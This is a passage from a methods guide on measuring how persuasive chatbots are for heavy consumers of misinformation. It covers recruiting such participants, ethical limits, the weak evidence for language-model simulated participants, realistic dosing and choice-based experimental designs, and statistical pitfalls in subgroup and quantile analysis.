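A cheap questionnaire can still help an evaluator decide whom to ask for browsing data. Suppose an evaluator surveys 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are heavy consumers, and the questionnaire flags 60% of the heavy consumers and 5% of everyone else. The evaluator would then ask 5,550 people for their data instead of 100,000, and about one in nine of them would be a heavy consumer.

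But the questionnaire missed 400 heavy consumers, who may differ from the 600 it found, for instance by being more secretive. Kalton and Anderson warn that if even a tiny fraction of a large group is wrongly screened out, those people can make up a sizeable part of a rare population. The evaluator should therefore also ask a random sample of the unflagged people for their data, to estimate how many heavy consumers the questionnaire missed.

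Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, used an approach like this to study extremist YouTube channels. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, plus 1,000 people who had expressed strong racial resentment or hostile sexism two years earlier and 1,000 who said they used YouTube very often. They then offered people with a suitable browser extra pay to install a tracker.

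The browser extension was installed by 39% of the representative sample and 31% of the frequent YouTube users. Only 10% of the resentful group installed it, although the team had chosen them as especially likely to watch the videos being studied. Some may have used an incompatible browser, but distrust is another obvious possible explanation.

Refusal on this scale would make the search many times larger. If only a tenth of heavy consumers agreed to tracking, the evaluator would have to approach about 4.4 million people to recruit 4,360 of them. The panel's own percentiles would also be unreliable. If 39% of everyone else agreed, true heavy consumers would make up only 0.25% of the panel, and at least three quarters of its top 1% would fall outside the top 1% of the population. A fixed cut-off, such as two visits to unreliable sites a week, avoids this problem if the evaluator has a good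 estimate of how many people in the population exceed it.

*Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) acknowledges that the more clearly researchers explain their tracking, the fewer people may take part, particularly those who value privacy. Being vague would be dishonest, so a better way to reduce refusals is to ask for less data. Zhao and colleagues describe software that processes a person's history on their own device, so the evaluator could receive only a count of visits to listed sites. This works less well for chatbots, because someone has to read the replies to judge whether they were false.

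If a large browsing panel exists, an evaluator should usually recruit from it first, then use one other route to reach some of the heavy consumers the panel misses.

### Ethical limits on the design

An experiment that recruits people because they see a lot of false content, and then shows them more, needs stricter rules than an ordinary persuasion experiment. These rules affect what the experiment can measure, so the evaluator should set them before calculating the sample size.

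Participants should consent separately to the use of their browsing history and to the conversation. In the YouTube study, people consented before the survey and again when they installed the tracker, which removed itself when the study ended. Costello and colleagues warned participants in the consent form that information in the study might not be accurate. Researchers should say in the invitation that browsing history affects who receives one, but they should not call anyone a consumer of misinformation, which would insult people and make them wary.

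The evaluator should exclude people in crisis, such as those with suicidal thoughts or symptoms of psychosis, and direct them to support. A short questionnaire beforehand will miss some of them, so someone should also be able to end a conversation that becomes worrying. These safeguards protect participants but remove some of the people at greatest risk, so the evaluator should report how many people they excluded and not claim that the results apply to them.

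The claims should be harmless if participants go on believing them. Akbulut and colleagues used invented supplements, funds and charities for this reason, and stopped participants from leaving the browser window to look them up. But researchers can't use invented claims to test whether a model entrenches a belief that someone already has. A story about a cover-up by a fictional company comes closer to such a test, since it might appeal to the distrust behind existing beliefs without giving anyone a reason to refuse a medicine or threaten a real person.

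Debriefing has to work on people who may not trust the person doing it. Costello and colleagues' corrections reversed the false beliefs on average, but all their participants started out unsure. For heavy consumers, the evaluator should test the debriefing on a small group first, ask about the claim again some weeks later, and offer another correction to anyone who still believes it.

A stopping rule sets out in advance what would end the experiment. For example, the evaluator could pause after the first 200 heavy consumers if their average belief after the debriefing is still 5 points higher than before the conversation. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error would be about 3.5 points, small enough to detect a 5-point difference. Someone outside the team should decide whether to stop, because the researchers have a reason to continue.

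### Can a language model play the part?

Simulating heavy consumers would avoid both the search for participants and the ethical problems. But simulated participants are useful for measuring persuasion only if their answers shift as real heavy consumers' beliefs would, and the evidence on this is discouraging.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. Six language models each simulated every participant, using that person's demographic details and personality scores. Five of the six made no systematic error in one direction when they were also given the person's real starting view, but all six failed this test when they had to estimate it.

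The simulated people also changed their minds more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts, and most of the models gave too few extreme answers. These are serious faults for an evaluator studying heavy consumers, who may hold extreme views, and the few people whose views change a great deal.

A simulation can look realistic and still get the effect of persuasion wrong. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared three models with data from experiments on climate messages with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions did, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were about twice as large. Giving the models examples from similar people made their answers more realistic but usually made their estimates of the effects less accurate. The three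 models were small and are now old, so newer ones may do better, but matching survey answers would not prove it.

Simulated people also behave differently from real people in conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that 49% of messages from a GPT-4o simulator were polite, compared with 15% of messages from real customers. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found that real ChatGPT users pushed back after 20.5% of replies that challenged their view and 8.2% of replies that endorsed it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, playing the same users, pushed back after 27.1% of each kind of reply.

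Most of the simulator's objections were to false claims, including claims it was supposed to believe. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but the simulated user explained why it was wrong. A simulated conspiracy believer who corrects the conspiracy theory would make a misleading model look much less dangerous. Another GPT model and two Claude models reacted to challenges and endorsements more like real users, though they pushed back too often overall. An evaluator therefore has to check each simulator separately.

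Simulators are still useful for testing an experiment before anyone takes part, and for finding dangerous replies that people should never see. Before using one to estimate effects, an evaluator would have to recruit some real heavy consumers and show that the simulator predicts how much their views change in an experiment whose results were not used to build it.

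## Give a realistic dose and let people choose

Once heavy consumers have agreed to take part, the evaluator has to decide what they should see and how often. A single assigned conversation is unrealistic for nearly everyone. It gives most people more exposure than usual, because they would never start talking to a chatbot designed to change their politics. Someone who discusses cover-ups with a chatbot every evening gets far less exposure than usual, and often from a chatbot that argues the opposite side.

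### What it costs to start a conversation

The 2025 study by Chen and colleagues is a rare attempt to measure both steps of persuasion, receiving a message and accepting it. It measured acceptance in two survey experiments with 10,417 participants. In the first, some people chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower fees state colleges charge local residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or a video about something else. The typical chat participant typed about 100 words.

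Compared with the unrelated video, the chatbot raised support for immigrants' access to college funding by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher raised it by 0.35. Five weeks later, 3,412 of the 5,198 participants answered again, and the effects had fallen to 0.21 and 0.20. The second experiment used a newer model and real campaign advertisements, and the chatbot again had no advantage. That finding is now out of date, because Chen and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the latest models outperform standard campaign advertisements.

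To include the first step, the team worked out what it costs to reach one person and divided by the lasting effect on that person:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / lasting effect

They took the chatbot's lasting effect to be 5 percentage points, because support for the college fees policy was about 5 points higher a month after the conversation. They then tried three ways of getting people to talk.

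| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advert on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through adverts on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The YouTube effect is so small because Chen and colleagues discounted it. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advert's effect in a survey would remain in real life. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The team used the 1%, which they call conservative, and assumed a high price for the advertising. They did not discount the chatbot's effect.

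With the median answer of 14%, a YouTube advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, a tenth of the cost of the Meta chatbot. If both methods had the same discount, the advert would be about 74 times cheaper, because reaching someone with an advert costs that much less. The chatbot arguably deserves a smaller discount, since a person who types replies is paying attention, while a person waiting for a video to start may not be. But the published comparison doesn't show that chatbots are the cheaper way to persuade voters.

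Running the model accounted for only 5 cents of the $3.68, and the rest went to finding someone willing to talk. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, lists getting people's attention among several bottlenecks that will limit AI persuasion. The point is strong for campaigns that have to win over people with no interest in talking to them, but weaker for heavy consumers of misinformation, who may start the conversations themselves.

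### What concentrated exposure does to the cost

The estimate assumes that every conversation is with a new person. Suppose instead that 220 people respond to the Meta adverts, and that 200 of them talk to the chatbot once and 20 talk to it 40 times each, for a total of 1,000 conversations. The adverts cost about $800 and the model $50. If repeat conversations don't make people more likely to be persuaded, the chatbot persuades 5% of the 220 people, or 11, at a cost of $77 each.

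This is almost the same as the original $74, because people who come back by themselves cost nearly nothing. But the total is only 11 persuaded voters, far fewer than the 50 you would get by multiplying 1,000 conversations by 5%. Concentration raises the cost more for the advert, because the advertiser pays for every view. If the same 220 people accounted for 1,000 views of the YouTube advert, and only each person's first view had any effect, the cost per persuaded voter would rise from $100 to about $455.

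The cost also depends on who responds to the advert. Suppose half of a survey panel already supports the policy, and the average effect of 5 points comes from moving the other half by 10 points. If nine in ten of the people who respond to the advert already support the policy, the average effect falls to 1 point and the cost rises to $368.

This calculation doesn't count a heavy consumer who already agrees with the chatbot as a persuaded voter, even if 40 conversations have made that person more willing to act on the belief.

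### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Kalla and colleagues ran a field experiment much closer to ordinary use, in which a chatbot covertly argued against people's views on an economic policy whenever the policy came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This seems right for the average user. The result also counts against the 2025 cost study's prediction that chatbots would very likely become more persuasive over time as users came to trust them. Eight weeks of use is not enough to produce a large effect, at least when a chatbot argues covertly against people's views.

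The 1 point is an average over everyone who had the altered chatbot, including anyone who never mentioned the policy, so the covert arguments may have had a larger effect on the people who saw them. If only a tenth of the people raised the policy, and the chatbot had no effect on the rest, the average effect on that tenth would be 10 points. An evaluator who runs a similar experiment should therefore count how often the subject came up for each person and report the counts with the effect.

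Heavy users of the chatbot would have had more chances to hear its arguments. The right way to check whether their views changed more is to measure everyone's chatbot use before the experiment and compare heavy users who had the altered chatbot with heavy users who had the ordinary one. Comparing heavy and light users of the altered chatbot would confuse its effect with other differences between them. Even an experiment of this size would give a very imprecise estimate for the heaviest users. If the three groups were about equal, the most active 1% of the covert group would be ten or eleven people, and the margin of error on the effect would be roughly 0.8 standard deviations either way, compared with an average effect of 0.034.

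The conclusion that nobody has to sit through open persuasion is also least reassuring for people who seek out such persuasion. Viewers of partisan television choose openly persuasive content every night. Someone who wants to hear that an election was stolen can ask a chatbot to make the case, and that conversation would be more like the one that moved opinion by 21 points. But the 21-point conversation argued against the participant's view, so an evaluator should assume it had more room to change opinion than one in which the chatbot and the user already agree.

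In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a model tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's stated views on issues such as housing and immigration. Arguing against people's views made them less confident for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that arguing for their views made them more confident. This gives some reason to expect small effects on people who choose a chatbot that agrees with them. Such a chatbot could still do harm by sustaining a belief that would otherwise have faded, and a test that ends after one conversation would miss that.

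### How quickly the effects fade

Much of the effect of one conversation disappears within weeks, but the rate depends on what researchers measure. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, 57% of the effect on the combined scale was left after five weeks. On the single question about college fees, an initial rise in support of about 13 points shrank to about 5 a month later, under 40% of the original effect. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found between 36% and 42% left after one month. In their 2026 contest with debaters, they found about a seventh left after five to ten months, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

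In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the effect of a persuasive conversation was slightly larger two weeks later than immediately afterwards, but with about 50 participants, chance could easily explain the increase. The shift in participants' moral judgments towards the chatbot's position scored 0.087 on the researchers' index immediately after the conversation and 0.158 two weeks later. The score after a neutral conversation also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the difference between the two conversations grew only from 0.107 to 0.128.

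For someone who talks to a chatbot regularly, the total effect depends on whether the next conversation comes before the last one has worn off. Suppose each conversation moves a person by 10 points and 40% of any change is left a month later. With one conversation a month, the total just after each conversation levels off at:

10 / (1 − 0.4) = 16.7 points

If the change fades at a constant rate, about 80% of it is left after a week, and the total change from weekly conversations would level off at about 49 points. With daily conversations, it would level off at 332 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Later conversations must therefore have less effect than the first, but an experiment with one conversation can't measure how much less.

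The effect doesn't fade at a constant rate either. If 40% of it remained after each month, only a hundredth of 1% would be left after ten months, not a seventh. A small part of the change seems to last much longer than the rest, though these figures come from different models and topics. If repeated conversations add to the lasting part, regular users' views could change a lot even though the effect of each conversation appears to wear off. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest that the real-world consequences of persuasive AI may depend on how often people talk to it.

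### Pay people to change their habits

Researchers can study people with heavy exposure by paying them to change it. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who also worked on the cost estimate and the eight-week experiment, did this with regular viewers of Fox News, the conservative American television channel. The 763 participants typically watched about 14 hours of Fox a week, according to Fortune (2022).

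Columbia Journalism Review reports that Broockman and Kalla randomly assigned more than 300 Fox viewers to watch CNN for $15 an hour during September 2020. They used regular quizzes to check that the participants were watching, which they did for nearly six hours a week on average. CNN was concentrating on COVID-19 and the integrity of the election, while Fox concentrated on race and protests. The switch had large effects on what viewers knew and believed about current events. According to Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla use the term "partisan coverage filtering" for a network reporting or leaving out information depending on whether it helps the network's side.

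A chatbot evaluation should copy several features of Broockman and Kalla's experiment. They chose people for their heavy exposure, used real programmes, and measured a dose of many hours over several weeks in people's own homes. The experiment also shows that people can watch 14 hours a week of one channel and still learn from another, so heavy exposure did not make them impossible to move.

Few of these Fox viewers would have watched CNN without being paid. Broockman said at a meeting, according to PolitiFact, that partisan channels are powerful partly because their viewers don't want to watch anything else. So the study measured CNN's effect on people who would normally avoid it. That is useful for designing a correction, but it is a poor guide to how another month of Fox would affect the same viewers.

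We also don't know exactly what CNN replaced. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction quotes the researchers as saying they did not explicitly tell people to stop watching Fox, so viewers could have recorded it for later. In a chatbot version, the evaluator should log all the assistants people use, or at least ask about them every week. Paying participants is also expensive. Six hours a week at $15 an hour comes to $90 per person, or $27,000 a week for 300 people.

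Researchers can also pay people to give something up. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The one-day comparison group was a clever choice because it meant everyone in the experiment had to be willing to stop. The two-week group became less lonely than the other group, and the difference remained two weeks after they started using AI again.

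An evaluator could use the same method to see whether heavy users' false beliefs weaken when they stop talking to a chatbot. This is much easier to defend ethically than giving them more false content. It would also measure the effect of conversations people choose for themselves, with the memory and habits that a laboratory chatbot lacks. However, a belief that took a year to form may not weaken in two weeks, so finding no change wouldn't rule out the chatbot as a cause.

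The loneliness results suggest another difficulty, because people without AI asked other people for help and spent more time socialising. If their false beliefs weakened, the cause might be a sceptical friend rather than the lack of a chatbot. Asking participants whom they talked to about the claim would help to separate these two explanations.

### Let some people choose

*Persuading the Enemy*, by De Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues, describes an experiment for measuring how content affects the people who would choose it. Researchers first ask everyone which option they prefer. They then randomly split people into two groups. People in the free-choice group pick an option themselves, and people in the assigned group are given one at random.

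Suppose 2,000 people each talk to one of two chatbots, a persuasive one that promotes a false claim or a neutral one that discusses travel. Half of them choose their chatbot, and the researchers assign the other half, 500 to each. Afterwards, everyone rates their belief in the claim from 0 to 100.

In the free-choice group, 20% choose the persuasive chatbot and end with an average belief of 70. The other 80% choose the neutral one and end at 40. People who choose a chatbot that promotes the claim probably believed it more to begin with, so the 30-point gap is not the chatbot's effect. In the assigned group, the averages are 50 with the persuasive chatbot and 44 with the neutral one, so the average effect is 6 points.

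To find the effect on the people who would choose the persuasive chatbot, we need to know where they would have ended up with the neutral one. Nobody in the free-choice group can show this. But the 500 people assigned to the neutral chatbot are a random sample of everyone, so about 20% of them would have chosen the persuasive one. The other 80% should average 40, like the people who chose the neutral chatbot freely. If m is the missing average:

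0.2 × m + 0.8 × 40 = 44

so m is 60. The same step for the people assigned to the persuasive chatbot gives the missing average for everyone else, which is 45.

| Average final belief | Would choose the persuasive chatbot (20%) | Would choose the neutral chatbot (80%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the persuasive chatbot | 70 | 45 | 50 |
| With the neutral chatbot | 60 | 40 | 44 |
| Effect | 10 | 5 | 6 |

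The persuasive chatbot moves the people who would choose it by 10 points and everyone else by 5. An ordinary experiment would have given an average effect of 6 points. If people only use this chatbot by choice, the relevant effect per conversation is 10 points.

The estimate is imprecise because dividing by 0.2 multiplies any error in the averages by five. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the 10-point estimate would have a margin of error of about 13 points. If only 1% of people chose the persuasive chatbot, the study would need many more participants for the calculation to be useful.

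Asking people for their preferences at the start helps here. If people choose what they said they would, the researchers can identify about 100 of the 500 people assigned to each chatbot who prefer the persuasive one. Comparing those two sets of 100 gives a margin of about 7 points, and the researchers can reduce it further by inviting extra people with that preference. The free-choice group shows how often people choose what they said they would. Stated preferences matter even more with three or more options, because the sum above then has too many unknown averages to solve. If people don't follow their stated preferences closely, the researchers can only calculate a range for the effect.

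The method assumes that a chatbot has the same effect on a person whether they chose it or were randomly assigned it. This could be wrong, since people may trust a chatbot more when they have picked it. An evaluator can check by comparing two groups of people who said they wanted the persuasive chatbot: those who then chose it and those who were randomly assigned it. If the assumption holds and stated preferences are accurate, the two groups should end up with similar beliefs.

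The other options also affect who picks the persuasive chatbot. When Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta, fewer than one in a hundred people who saw the paid offer wrote even two messages. If an experiment offers only a persuasive chatbot and one about travel, 20% of people might pick the persuasive one simply because travel bores them. Experiments should always include an option to do something else, such as read an article or finish early for the same pay.

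### A chatbot study over several weeks

An evaluator can adapt the design to chatbots by letting people choose an assistant and keep it. Participants first share their chatbot history, rate their belief in a story about a cover-up by a fictional company, and say which of three assistants they would like. One assistant questions official accounts, one keeps to mainstream sources, and one avoids the news. Half of the participants then get their chosen assistant for eight weeks and use it as much or as little as they like.

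The evaluator should pay this half for answering questionnaires, not for having conversations, because otherwise the payment determines the dose. People may still talk to the model for a flat fee. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but their conversations lasted seven turns on average. They had already signed up for a paid study, so uptake would be lower outside one.

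The evaluator randomly assigns each person in the other half an assistant, a number of sessions and the times of those sessions. Timing matters because somebody whose last session was yesterday will look more persuaded than somebody whose only session was seven weeks ago, even if repetition has no effect. The table gives invented results for the sceptical assistant, in points above a group that had no sessions with it.

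| Sessions | End of week 8 | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| One, in week 1 | 4 | 3 |
| One, in week 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Eight, one a week | 18 | 9 |

At the end of week 8, the effect of eight sessions is less than twice that of one recent session. Three months later, the remaining effect of the eight sessions is three times as large as that of the single session. An evaluator would conclude that repetition adds little if they stopped measuring at week 8, but that it adds a great deal if they gave the single session only in week 1.

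The free-choice half shows what dose people get when nobody sets it for them. Suppose that of 1,000 people, 900 never open the sceptical assistant, 80 use it once and 20 use it eight times. Those 20 people account for two thirds of the sessions. Based on the effects left after three months, they also account for 180 of the 420 points of lasting change, or 43%.

This sum assumes that people who choose eight sessions respond like people who were assigned eight. The evaluator can partly check this with the preferences people stated at the start. Among those who said they wanted the sceptical assistant, the evaluator can compare people assigned to eight sessions with people assigned to none, and use the difference as the effect for the 20 heavy users instead of the general effect.

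Some people will drop out, especially from the group with eight sessions. Chen and colleagues lost about a third of their participants in the five weeks after a single conversation. If the people who leave are the ones who dislike the assistant, it will look more persuasive than it is. The evaluator should pay everyone to answer the final questionnaires, including people who have stopped using the assistant, and compare groups by the number of sessions assigned rather than the number completed.

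Measuring lasting effects conflicts with the duty to correct false claims quickly, because a correction in week 8 would spoil a measurement taken three months later. For the delayed measurement, the assistant can give one-sided but accurate arguments about a minor policy, which leave nobody misinformed about a fact that matters to them. The evaluator can use the false story in a separate set of sessions and correct it the same day. The delayed measurement would then show how fast ordinary persuasion fades in heavy consumers, though the effect of a false story that confirms their suspicions might last longer.

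## Analyse the results without averaging the risk away

An evaluator who has recruited plenty of heavy consumers can still overlook them in the analysis. The best protection is to preregister the main analysis in a dated public plan before anyone sees the results. The plan should state the cut-off for heavy consumers and how the evaluator measured their exposure before the experiment. Otherwise the evaluator could try cut-offs of the top 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% and report whichever gives the most striking result.

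### Combine the group estimates

The evaluator first estimates the effect separately in each exposure group, by comparing people who talked to the persuasive model with people in the control condition. Suppose the effect is 3 points for heavy consumers, with a standard error (the typical size of an estimate's chance error) of 1 point. For everyone else it is 1 point, with a standard error of 0.5. If heavy consumers have 80% of exposures:

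exposure-weighted effect = 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 points

standard error = √(0.8² × 1² + 0.2² × 0.5²) ≈ 0.8 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 4.2 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the heavy consumers, so recruiting more of the others would hardly narrow the interval. A standard error of 1 point is optimistic, because achieving it would take about 2,500 heavy consumers if ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. With 300 heavy consumers, which is more realistic, the interval would run from about −2 to 7 points.

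The 80% is an estimate too. If its standard error is 10 percentage points, the evaluator adds a term for it:

extra variance ≈ (3 − 1)² × 0.1² = 0.04

This raises the standard error of the exposure-weighted effect only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.83. But nobody has measured the top share for chatbots, so the evaluator should also report the result for a much lower share. With a top share of 5%, the exposure-weighted effect is 1.1 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.0.

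Using two groups also assumes that, within each group, people with more exposure respond like people with less. The evaluator could instead weight each heavy consumer by their exposure, but the estimate can be very imprecise when a few people account for most of the exposure. In the imaginary town where one of the ten heavy consumers saw 750 of the 1,000 articles, the weighted average would be about as precise as an ordinary average of fewer than two people. A separate estimate for the top 0.1% is easier to interpret, if the sample includes enough of them.

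### Why the groups differ

The evaluator randomly assigned the conversations but not the years of browsing beforehand, so these results can't establish that seeing a lot of false content makes people easier to persuade. *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (2017) shows that comparing effect sizes between people with and without a trait is not enough to determine how the trait itself changes the effect. That requires further assumptions, in particular that the researchers have measured whatever else distinguishes people with the trait.

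Suppose the model moves isolated people by 4 points and everyone else by 1, regardless of how much false content they see. If two thirds of heavy consumers are isolated and nobody else is, the average is again 3 points for heavy consumers and 1 point for everyone else. Blocking conspiracy sites would then reduce heavy consumers' exposure without making them any harder to persuade.

The exposure-weighted effect is still 2.6 points whatever the reason for the gap, because the people who have most of the exposure move by 3 points on average. If the evaluator adjusted for isolation, the gap between the exposure groups would disappear, and the adjusted effect of 1 point would badly understate the risk. The adjustment is useful for choosing a remedy, but the evaluator should leave it out when estimating harm.

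### Test the difference itself

The gap between heavy consumers and others is 2 points, with a standard error of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.1. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 4.2, so the two groups might respond equally, even though the effect in each group is statistically significant.

Now suppose the estimate for the others had been 0.9 points instead of 1. It would no longer be significant, while the effect on heavy consumers still would be. A careless report might then say that the model persuades heavy consumers but not ordinary people, although the results have barely changed. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), from a statistics blog at Columbia University, points out that two runs of the same experiment could easily produce p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect.)

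Mistakes of this kind can last for decades. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of aspirin for people who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke. The trial seemed to show that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women, but only 179 of the 585 patients were women. American regulators approved aspirin for this use only in men and did not include women until 1998. An evaluator with 50 heavy consumers could miss a large effect in the same way and call the model safe for them.

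### Searching many groups

The more groups an evaluator compares, the more likely it is that one will stand out by chance. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) describes a trial of aspirin for suspected heart attacks. Within a month, 804 of the 8,587 patients on aspirin had died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 without it. To show how misleading subgroups can be, the researchers divided the patients by star sign. Aspirin seemed useless for Libras and Geminis, of whom 150 died with it and 147 without, but it seemed to halve the number of deaths among Capricorns.

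Something similar may have happened in research on chatbots. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments on which features of a debunking conversation make it work. In the second, debunking lowered belief by 8.3 points more among women than among men (p = 0.003). Three other datasets, including both of the team's 2024 experiments, showed no such difference. The team had tested about a dozen characteristics. With 12 independent tests and no real differences, there is a 46% chance that at least one will be significant at the usual 5% level. A p-value as low as 0.003 would be much rarer, but the team's Bayesian analysis still put the evidence for a real difference at less than 2 to 1.

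This is also a reason to be cautious about the similar difference between men and women in the earlier studies of people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The evidence on trust in AI is stronger. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people, the debunking effect was about 2.1 points larger for each extra point on a seven-point trust scale, and this pattern did not differ detectably between the experiments.

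Peto advises specifying one subgroup comparison in advance and predicting its direction, and otherwise giving the overall result more weight than the results for separate groups. For an evaluation of misinformation, that comparison should be between heavy consumers and everyone else. The evaluator can still explore age, isolation and other traits, but should report how many comparisons they made and check any surprising result in new data.

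Statisticians often use partial pooling to move noisy group estimates towards a common value, but this can understate the risk when most exposure falls on one small group. If effects typically vary by about 1 point between groups, partial pooling would move the heavy-consumer estimate from 3 points to 2, halfway towards the common value of 1. The exposure-weighted effect would fall from 2.6 to 1.8 points. Pooling tends to reduce error when there are many groups, but here it most affects the group with 80% of the weight. An evaluator who uses it should also publish the original estimate.

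### Let software look for the groups

Machine-learning methods can search for combinations of traits that researchers did not think to specify. They estimate the conditional average treatment effect, which is the average effect among people with the same measured traits, such as 70-year-olds who distrust doctors and use a chatbot every day. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most detailed average effect that the measured traits can support.

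The conspiracy researchers used a causal forest, which builds many decision trees. Each tree divides people by traits, such as age or trust in AI, where the effect seems to differ most. An "honest" tree uses one part of the data to choose the divisions and another to estimate the effect in each group. This reduces the risk of labelling a group susceptible when its large effect is due to chance.

The software can't make up for a shortage of heavy consumers in the sample. If each tree uses half of a general sample of 1,000 and splits that half in two, it has only two or three heavy consumers from whom to estimate effects, and all of them may have talked to the same chatbot. The forest's prediction for heavy consumers then comes mostly from other people of similar age and politics. If nobody measured exposure, as in the conspiracy studies, the forest can't distinguish heavy consumers from everyone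 else.

Random forests can also find differences that don't exist. In a simulation in the *Fisher-Schultz Lecture* (2017), the true effect was zero for everybody, yet a random forest predicted clearly different effects for different groups. The lecture's solution is to use one part of the data to sort people by predicted effect, and a separate part to measure the average effect in each group. If the group with the highest predictions also shows a larger effect in the new data, the forest has found a real difference.

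Researchers also commonly make the opposite mistake of missing real differences. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) warns that these methods may do this when there are many traits and few participants. Bi and colleagues think too much flexibility is usually the greater danger. With only a few hundred heavy consumers, a comparison specified in advance is more trustworthy than the results of a forest.

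### Why the upper quantiles mislead

Even a perfect forest would predict only the average effect for people with the same traits, since no experiment can observe the effect on one person. Testing the same person with and without the model doesn't solve the problem, because the first conversation may have changed them.

Comparing the most extreme beliefs in the two groups can give a wrong estimate of how far the model moved the people it affected most. If the 90th percentile of belief is 80 in the control group and 100 in the group that talked to the model, the model did not necessarily move the most affected people by 20 points. This imaginary example with four people shows why.

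| Person | Without the model | With the model, version A | With the model, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Ben | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Carl | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Dee | 80 | 100 | 80 |

In both versions, the ratings with the model are 40, 60, 80 and 100. The average rises by 20 points, and so does the rating at each rank. In version A, the model raises everyone's rating by 20 points. In version B, it raises only Ana's rating, by 80 points, so Dee's, which is the highest without the model, doesn't change. An experiment that observes different people in each condition can't distinguish the two versions, however large it is.

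A change in the quantiles reveals individual effects only under rank invariance, which *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022) defines as everyone keeping the same rank in both conditions, as in version A. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) needed this assumption to estimate that about 90% of borrowers would benefit from mandatory regular repayments. Without it, the study could only bound the fraction. Rank invariance is hard to believe for persuasion, because it would mean that a model never makes an undecided person more convinced than an existing believer.

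*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains that the variance of individual effects generally can't be estimated consistently, but it can be bounded. In the earlier experiment on health conspiracies, changes in belief had a standard deviation of 16.7 points with the chatbot and 5.8 in the control group. Apart from sampling error, the standard deviation of the individual effects must therefore lie between 10.9 points (the difference between these figures) and 22.5 points (their sum). Even the lower bound is larger than the average effect of about 8 points.

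### Put bounds on how many people the model harms

The same approach can show how many people a model might harm. Suppose 10% of the control group holds a dangerous belief at the end of an experiment, compared with 12% of the group that talked to the model. The model may have convinced just 2% of people, while another 10% would have held the belief anyway. At the other extreme, all 12% may be new believers, and the model may have talked a different 10% out of the belief. In general:

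max(p₁ − p₀, 0) ≤ share newly harmed ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

Here p₁ is the proportion who hold the belief after talking to the model, and p₀ is the proportion in the control group. A larger sample makes p₁ and p₀ more precise but does not bring the two bounds closer together.

If the model never talks anyone out of the belief, the share is exactly 2%. Economists call this a monotonicity assumption. In *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, Jun and Lee (2025) use such assumptions to bound the effect of televised election debates, and find that even the upper bounds are modest. No group in Coppock's experiments moved away from a message, which makes monotonicity more plausible for persuasion. But a group can move towards a message on average while some of its members move away, so an evaluator should show the results with and without the assumption.

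Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, shows how to narrow the range using traits that researchers measured before the experiment. For a harmful belief, the bounds are:

E[max(τ(X), 0)] ≤ share newly harmed ≤ E[min(μ₁(X), 1 − μ₀(X))]

X is a person's traits. Among people with those traits, μ₁(X) is the proportion who hold the belief after talking to the model, μ₀(X) is the proportion in the control condition, and τ(X) is the difference. E is the average over everyone. These are the tightest bounds the data allow. In effect, the evaluator applies the simple formula to each kind of person and averages the results.

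Suppose a tenth of participants already leaned towards the claim before the experiment.

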